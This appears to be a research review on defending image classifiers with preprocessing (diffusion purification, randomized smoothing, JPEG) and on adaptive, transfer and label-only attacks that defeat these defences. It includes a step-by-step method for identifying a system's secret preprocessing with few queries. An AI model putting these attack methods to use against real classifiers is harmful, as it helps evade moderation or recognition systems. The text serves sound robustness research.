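PixelDefend, another ICLR 2018 defence, uses a generative model that estimates how probable an image is, one pixel at a time. It searches near the input for a more probable image and passes that to the classifier. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They dismissed an attack on the complete system because the long computation makes gradients vanish and takes a lot of compute to differentiate.

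Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating PixelDefend's search, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image that a trained generator can produce. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator could produce but the classifier mislabelled. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so it would offer no protection against them. The actual search is imperfect and often disrupted the perturbation, which is why their BPDA attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

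### Diffusion purification step by step

Diffusion models are much better image generators. They learn to remove Gaussian noise from images, and can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a preprocessing defence called DiffPure:

1. Add a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the incoming image.
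2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, most of which add a little new randomness.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

If $x'$ is the incoming image and $\eta$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every value, the first step produces

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta.$$

The number $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise time $t$ increases. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the object the classifier should recognise.

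On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used $t = 0.1$, for which $\alpha$ is about 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 on the usual diffusion scale from −1 to 1. This is about five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation on the 0-to-1 scale, which becomes 0.063 on the diffusion scale.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise never makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images less alike, but this does not mean the two are nearly identical at the chosen noise level. A perturbation of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has an L2 length of about 3.3 after the scaling in the formula, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise along the same direction. The noise alone therefore does not hide the perturbation, and the denoising steps must remove it.

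Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, make the related criticism that DiffPure uses a model trained to restore noisy clean images and assumes that noisy adversarial images are similar enough to these. Their alternative also trains the model on adversarial images, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was on average 4.4 percentage points higher than DiffPure's.

Nie and colleagues originally reported that DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier had 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 89.0% without an attack. The best adversarially trained network of the same type, without extra training data, had 65.2% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 40.9% robust accuracy at 4/255.

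### How better gradients lowered the figures

DiffPure is difficult to attack mainly because ordinary backpropagation through dozens of denoising steps requires enough memory to store the intermediate results of each one. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the computed gradient inaccurate.

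In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead differentiated a shorter process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker uses this surrogate only to compute the perturbation, and the full defence then purifies the perturbed image. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10. The AutoAttack result with adjoint gradients comes from Nie and colleagues, and the others from Lee and Kim.

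| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.8% |

BPDA is the weakest attack here, although it was enough to defeat JPEG. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this weakness to the identity stand-in, which approximates diffusion purifiers poorly because they change an image substantially even when there is no attack. A BPDA result alone is therefore weak evidence of how robust a diffusion purifier is.

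BPDA can also overstate the robustness of learned filters that don't use diffusion. DISCO, which predicts clean colour values from nearby parts of the image, kept 47.2% accuracy under BPDA, but accuracy fell to 0% when Lee and Kim used its true gradients.

Li and colleagues computed DiffPure's full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step left DiffPure with 45.8% accuracy. Doubling either the steps or the draws made no meaningful difference, which suggests that this type of attack had reached its limit. DiffPure keeps far more accuracy than JPEG or total-variation denoising did in adaptive tests, but much less than Nie and colleagues claimed.

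On ImageNet, Lee and Kim measured 38.7%, close to the 40.9% originally reported. They ran only 20 attack steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so the smaller drop may reflect the weaker attack. Their variant, which purifies the image eight times with gradually increasing noise, reached 42.2%, slightly above the 39.1% of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, the variant reached 55.8%, ten points below adversarial training.

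### What purification removes

Much of DiffPure's apparent advantage came from randomness. In the original tests, replacing the random denoising steps with deterministic ones lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. In stronger tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy was 45.8% with a random sampler and 41.2% with a deterministic one. The samplers and test conditions differ, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 5, so the original attack probably handled the randomness badly.

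*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using an attack that faces no randomness. It finds that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on random variation to avoid effective attack directions and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purification rarely restores the original input and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation.

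Attempts to preserve more of the image can preserve the attack too. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, pulls the purified image towards its input to keep the content recognisable. Lee and Kim tested it without this guidance and with two measures of similarity:

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared pixel difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
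| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Under BPDA, guidance seems almost free. The stronger attack shows that every gain in clean accuracy came with a large loss of robustness.

Combining purification with adversarial training did not help either, although Nie and colleagues had reported an improvement. In Lee and Kim's tests, one adversarially trained network kept 69.0% accuracy by itself, 58.2% with purification, and 53.0% with twice as many noise steps. The network had learned to resist small perturbations of ordinary images, but purification gave it different images to classify.

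*DiffAttack* (2023) finds that purifiers with short diffusion processes are easier to attack because their gradients are easier to compute, while those with long processes lose too much accuracy on clean images. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a purifier with nine diffusion steps lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to about 20%. The experiment began with 64 correctly classified images and took two days on two high-end graphics processors. The researchers' attack on a stronger purifier did no better than random noise, which they took as a failure of the attack's gradients rather than proof of robustness.

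An attacker can also abandon the L-infinity budget. DiffBreak (Kassis et al., 2025) makes low-frequency changes and limits them by a measure of perceived similarity. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. This result is not directly comparable with the 46% at 8/255, because DiffBreak may change individual pixel values by more. It does show that learned filters, like traditional ones, can fail to remove smooth perturbations.

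Diffusion purification is slow too. Guesmi and Shafique measured between 5.5 and 17.1 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the amount of noise, compared with about 2 milliseconds for JPEG in Das and colleagues' tests. Guesmi and Shafique could not run BPDA with EOT on DiffPure because it needed too much memory. The clean and AutoAttack accuracies they list for DiffPure exactly match those of Nie and colleagues, so they do not come from a new test.

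### Randomized smoothing: a vote with a proof

Randomized smoothing also adds Gaussian noise to the image, but it classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Let $\eta$ now have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

$$G(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big[c(x+\eta) = k\big].$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the second most common. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that $G$ gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

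$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, because a standard normal number is below 2.33 in 99% of cases.

The probability $p_B$ cannot exceed $1-p_A$, so the radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99% of noisy copies receive the same label, the radius is at least 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. No perturbation with an L2 length below 0.58 can change the smoothed label, even if the attacker knows the network, the noise distribution and the voting procedure.

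The proof assumes the worst possible classifier with the observed $p_A$. Altering the image by $\delta$ shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. The top label's probability falls most if a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ separates it from the other labels. It then falls from $\Phi(a)$ to $\Phi(a - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $a = \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The label keeps a majority as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma a$. The proof does not use the classifier's gradients, so masking them cannot affect the guarantee.

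The defender estimates $p_A$ from a finite number of copies, so must allow for sampling error. The table gives the radius at 99.9% confidence for $\sigma = 0.25$ in the best case, where every copy receives the same label.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

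A larger radius therefore requires many more passes through the network or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the picture harder to classify. Li and colleagues consider the sampling time a major obstacle to practical use.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. Guesmi and Shafique cite published certified accuracies of 56% at a radius of 0.5, 45% at 1 and 20% at 3 for an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on both noise and adversarial images. They report higher accuracies for DRIFT at the same radii, but acknowledge that these were measured under attack and carry no guarantee.

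Denoised smoothing uses a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before classification, so the defender can use an ordinary classifier that would perform poorly on noisy images by itself. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single function, so it holds however well the denoiser works, although a bad denoiser lowers $p_A$ and therefore the radius. Diffusion models are a natural choice of denoiser, and Li and colleagues note that they have shown potential for improving certified robustness. Running all of DiffPure's denoising steps would take 17 seconds per copy, or nearly five hours for 1,000 copies, so a practical version needs far fewer steps.

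Denoised smoothing and DiffPure use similar operations, but the robustness claimed for DiffPure covers much larger perturbations. DiffPure's ImageNet setting adds noise roughly equivalent to $\sigma = 0.26$ on the 0-to-1 scale. Its reported accuracy is for an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which permits an L2 distance of up to 6.1 on a 224 by 224 image, more than ten times the certified radius of 0.58. That radius guarantees protection against L-infinity perturbations only up to 0.0015, less than half of one step in an 8-bit image.

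## Attackers who cannot see the preprocessing

An attacker with full knowledge of the system can bring a classifier's accuracy close to zero even when JPEG compression or total-variation denoising defends it. Many real attackers see only a website or app that accepts pictures, and its operator reveals neither the network's weights nor the preprocessing. This setting is the best remaining case for simple filters, because the attacker has to craft adversarial images on a different model and hope they transfer, or query the system repeatedly.

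### Images computed on another network

Guo and colleagues tested transfer by computing adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50, at a dissimilarity of 0.06, and classifying them with networks retrained on filtered images. Their best system used an Inception-v4 and combined total variation, image quilting and cropping. It gave half the weight to the prediction for the quilted image, split the other half among ten total-variation reconstructions, and averaged over ten random crops.

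The table shows accuracy in per cent. The middle column gives the earlier results for an attacker who has the retrained network's weights but ignores the filter.

| Attack | Quilting, ResNet-50, retrained weights secret | Quilting, ResNet-50, retrained weights known | Best combination, Inception-v4, weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07 | 69.66 | 75.10 |
| FGSM | 65.45 | 39.55 | 70.37 |
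| I-FGSM | 65.59 | 33.22 | 71.52 |
| DeepFool | 65.20 | 34.54 | 71.47 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 64.11 | 30.51 | 70.50 |

The best combination keeps about 71% accuracy under all four attacks, less than five points below its accuracy on unaltered images. But much of this protection comes from keeping the retrained weights secret. With quilting, accuracy is 26 to 34 points lower when the attacker has those weights, even though neither attacker accounts for the filter. Guo and colleagues do not report how well the networks classify the transferred images without a filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

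Das and colleagues ran a similar test in the SHIELD study. They computed adversarial images on a ResNet-v2 50 and gave them to two other networks, which they had not retrained. Without a filter or an attack, the accuracy of Inception-v4 is 80.2% and that of ResNet-v2 101 is 77.0%. The "random" columns use SHIELD's random choice of quality for each block.

| Attack | Inception-v4, best JPEG quality | Inception-v4, random | ResNet-v2 101, best JPEG quality | ResNet-v2 101, random |
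|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.05% | 75.90% | 76.48% | 73.70% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 79.00% | 75.80% | 76.20% | 73.60% |
| DeepFool | 78.91% | 76.29% | 76.19% | 73.70% |
| I-FGSM | 74.84% | 73.20% | 70.06% | 69.40% |
| FGSM | 71.00% | 70.01% | 64.18% | 64.64% |

This test also lacks results without a filter, but the best JPEG settings suggest how well the attacks transferred. On Inception-v4, the best quality was 100 against every attack, so stronger compression only lowered accuracy. The perturbations had probably lost most of their effect on a different architecture, which left little for JPEG to remove. ResNet-v2 101 is more like the network under attack, and its best quality was lower, at 70 against I-FGSM and 40 against FGSM. A defender would have to choose the quality without knowing which attack to expect.

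Both groups ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$, although a larger $\kappa$ improves transfer. Their results are therefore upper bounds on accuracy against a more careful attacker.

The simplified version of SHIELD, which used JPEG at qualities 90, 80 and 70, came 16th out of more than 100 in the 2017 defence contest at the machine-learning conference NIPS. It faced attacks that Das and colleagues had not designed. The rank is good for such a simple method, but it does not show how many images the system classified correctly or whether the attacks took compression into account.

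### Attacks that need only the label

An attacker who can query the system need not rely on transfer. Some query attacks use the scores for each class, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced a decision-based attack called the Boundary Attack. It starts with a large perturbation that causes the wrong label, then shrinks it step by step, keeping only changes that leave the label wrong. Brendel and colleagues also applied it to two image-recognition systems from the company Clarifai.

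Later attacks, such as HopSkipJump, estimate a gradient from the labels. At a point $x$ near the decision boundary, the attacker draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1, takes a small step $\alpha$ in each and computes

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x+\alpha u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. Suppose an image has two pixel values and the attacker tries four directions: right, left, up and down. If right and up give the wrong label and the other two give the correct one, the average is (0.5, 0.5). This points up and to the right, away from the region of the correct label.

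Rounding does not stop this method the way it stops backpropagation, because the attacker never differentiates anything. But a filter can still waste the attacker's queries by turning several nearby images into the same output. Those images all get the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from the differences between them.

### The cost of ignoring ordinary preprocessing

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini measured this effect on an ImageNet ResNet-18 in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022). They studied preprocessing that most image systems use anyway, such as resizing and cropping, as well as JPEG and reduced colour depth. The table gives the average L2 distance between the original images and the adversarial images produced by untargeted HopSkipJump. A larger distance means a weaker attack.

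| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | Not applicable |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| 4-bit colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

An attack that ignores the preprocessing produces a perturbation up to seven times larger than one that accounts for it. More queries do not solve the problem. In tests of another attack, QEBA, against resizing and JPEG compression, the perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and never became as small as that of the informed attack.

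The figures for resizing exaggerate the protection, however. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel in 21, so an attacker who spreads a perturbation over the whole image needs an L2 distance $\sqrt{21} \approx 4.6$ times as large, which matches the increase from 3.6 to 16.5. But the original image also has 21 times as many pixels as the resized one, so the typical change per pixel value stays the same, at about 2.4 out of 255. The larger perturbation is therefore probably no easier to see. With bilinear resizing, which averages neighbouring pixels, the typical change rises to 3.7.

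JPEG offers more protection against the uninformed attacker. If the original images were 224 by 224 pixels, the distance of 9.2 corresponds to a typical change of about 6 out of 255 in each colour value, two and a half times as much as without compression.

An attacker who knows about the resizing can avoid it by shrinking the image, attacking the small version and then computing the smallest change to the original that produces the attacked small image when resized. JPEG needs a different approach because its output is rounded. Sitawarin and colleagues compress their test images before sending them. Compressing them again changes little, so the classifier receives nearly the images that the attacker intended. They then use Shin and Song's smooth approximation of JPEG to convert the estimated gradient into a change to the original image.

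When JPEG compression is the defence, an attacker who knows about it needs a smaller perturbation than one attacking the undefended network, 1.5 compared with 3.6, possibly because JPEG's rounding enlarges some changes.

Combining several steps gives more protection. Sitawarin and colleagues resized images from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224 and compressed them at quality 60. In a targeted attack, the average distance between the original and adversarial images was 283.1 for the uninformed attacker and 153.7 for the informed one. The informed attacker's distance corresponds to a typical change of 22 out of 255 per pixel value, compared with 13 for the same attack on the network without preprocessing. An ordinary pipeline can therefore hinder even an informed attacker who sees only labels.

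Preprocessing can also introduce weaknesses. An image-scaling attack produces a large picture that looks like something else once the system shrinks it. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz combined a scaling attack with a label-only attack on the classifier and found that most existing defences against scaling attacks were ineffective against the combination.

### Identifying a secret filter

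Sitawarin and colleagues also showed how an attacker can find out which preprocessing a system uses. The method tests one guess at a time:

1. Find two images that differ by a single step of 1/255 in one pixel but receive different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Both images are so close to the decision boundary that almost any small change may alter one of their labels.
2. Guess a filter, for example JPEG at quality 75. Change both images in a way that this filter would remove completely.
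3. Send the changed images to the system. If the guess is right, both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change.
4. Repeat with other changes until a wrong guess would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

They tried this on ImageNet classifiers that the model-sharing site Hugging Face runs for the public, using ten randomly chosen models for each experiment.

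| What the attacker has to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Any centre crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Resizing, common sizes and methods only | 49 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

Identifying resizing takes far fewer queries when the attacker tries only common settings, because many developers use the same ones. The attacker also has to identify the filter only once and can reuse the result for every later image. QEBA needed about 10,000 queries to reach its smallest perturbation for one image, so 70 extra queries add less than 1%.

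Sitawarin and colleagues did not test median filtering or total-variation denoising. The method should work on a median filter, because the attacker can slightly change a pixel without changing the output if that pixel is the brightest in every window that contains it. Total variation with random pixel dropout would be harder to identify, because an image very close to the decision boundary might get different labels when the attacker sends it twice.

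Randomness is more useful against query attacks than against attackers who have the model's weights. Fu and colleagues tested a defence that adds a little random noise to each image, using a WideResNet-50 and images it normally classifies correctly. Without the defence, Square Attack, which uses the class scores, reduced accuracy to 1.6%. With the defence, accuracy was 46% or 53%, depending on the noise level, and none of three modified versions of the attack lowered it by more than a further fraction of a point. The noise also caused errors on 3% to 4% of images that had not been attacked.

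The attacker in this test had only 2,500 queries per image. None of the modified versions tried the obvious response, which is to send the same image several times and average out the noise. Averaging ten answers would take ten times as many queries, so the noise makes the attack harder but not impossible.

### One attempt and no feedback

Some attackers cannot query the system at all. For example, people who want to protect their photographs from face recognition may alter them before posting, without knowing which system will process them later. They have to prepare for many possible pipelines at once.

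Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, studied this case with 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities. The attacker knew the recognition network but not the preprocessing, which finds the face, crops the picture to it and resizes the result. The researchers compared seven face detectors and four resizing methods.

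When the attacker and the system used the same face detector, nearly every attack succeeded. With different detectors, the success rate fell as low as 22%, because the detectors crop faces differently and the perturbation no longer lines up with the features the network uses. The resizing method hardly mattered. This does not contradict the results of Sitawarin and colleagues, because their uninformed attacker ignored resizing completely, whereas this attacker accounted for resizing but assumed the wrong method.

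Croft and colleagues then averaged the loss over nine preprocessing functions at each step, five with different face detectors and four with random resizing. This works like EOT but averages over possible filters instead of the random draws of one filter. The success rates below are for attacks that originally used the MTCNN detector, against a system that used OpenCV's detector.

| Attack | One detector | Average over nine functions |
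|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 66% | 90% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 69% | 89% |
| TIP-IM | 84% | 90% |

The attacker chose from the same seven detectors used in the tests. The results therefore show that averaging works when the true filter is on the attacker's list, but not how well it works against an unfamiliar filter. A list of common settings for JPEG or median filtering would be short.

### Is a secret filter worth having?

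Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that research on adversarial examples has become disconnected from practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which had classified some 9,000 web pages with low confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike the training data. A small sample of the others used evasion tricks known for decades.

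Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, so a defence is useful if it raises the cost of an attack. They therefore see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. By this standard, JPEG compression could be worthwhile even though an expert can defeat it.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The phishing data contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it excluded any page that the detector confidently misclassified, as a strong gradient attack might make it do. The database includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove their claim about gradients.

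An attacker may also search for adversarial inputs without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Label-only attacks on images work similarly and can succeed against a classifier that filters its inputs.

The economic argument can also weaken the case for filters. If attackers prefer crude tricks to computed perturbations, a filter that removes small perturbations defends against an attack they rarely use. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a moderation system might crop it or cover part of it, and JPEG compression would not undo either change.

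The opposing argument starts from Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works, and holds that a filter is hard to keep secret. The strongest evidence comes from Sitawarin and colleagues, who could usually identify common preprocessing with a few dozen queries. Once someone has built an attack into a tool, others can also reuse it without understanding gradients.

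Which argument applies depends mainly on how much the system reveals. The case against relying on secrecy applies to a public service that returns labels immediately and allows thousands of cheap queries, particularly if it uses a standard model and library. It also applies to an app that runs the classifier on the user's device, where an attacker can extract both the weights and the filter and use the full-knowledge attacks.

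The argument for defences that only make attacks harder fits systems that give little or no feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which are meant to block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker cannot easily tell which change made a difference. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders are not supposed to query. An image filter in a system of this kind could stop some transferred perturbations with little drawback. Most of the protection would still come from the secret weights and the lack of feedback, and an operator who published the model or opened it to queries would lose that protection.
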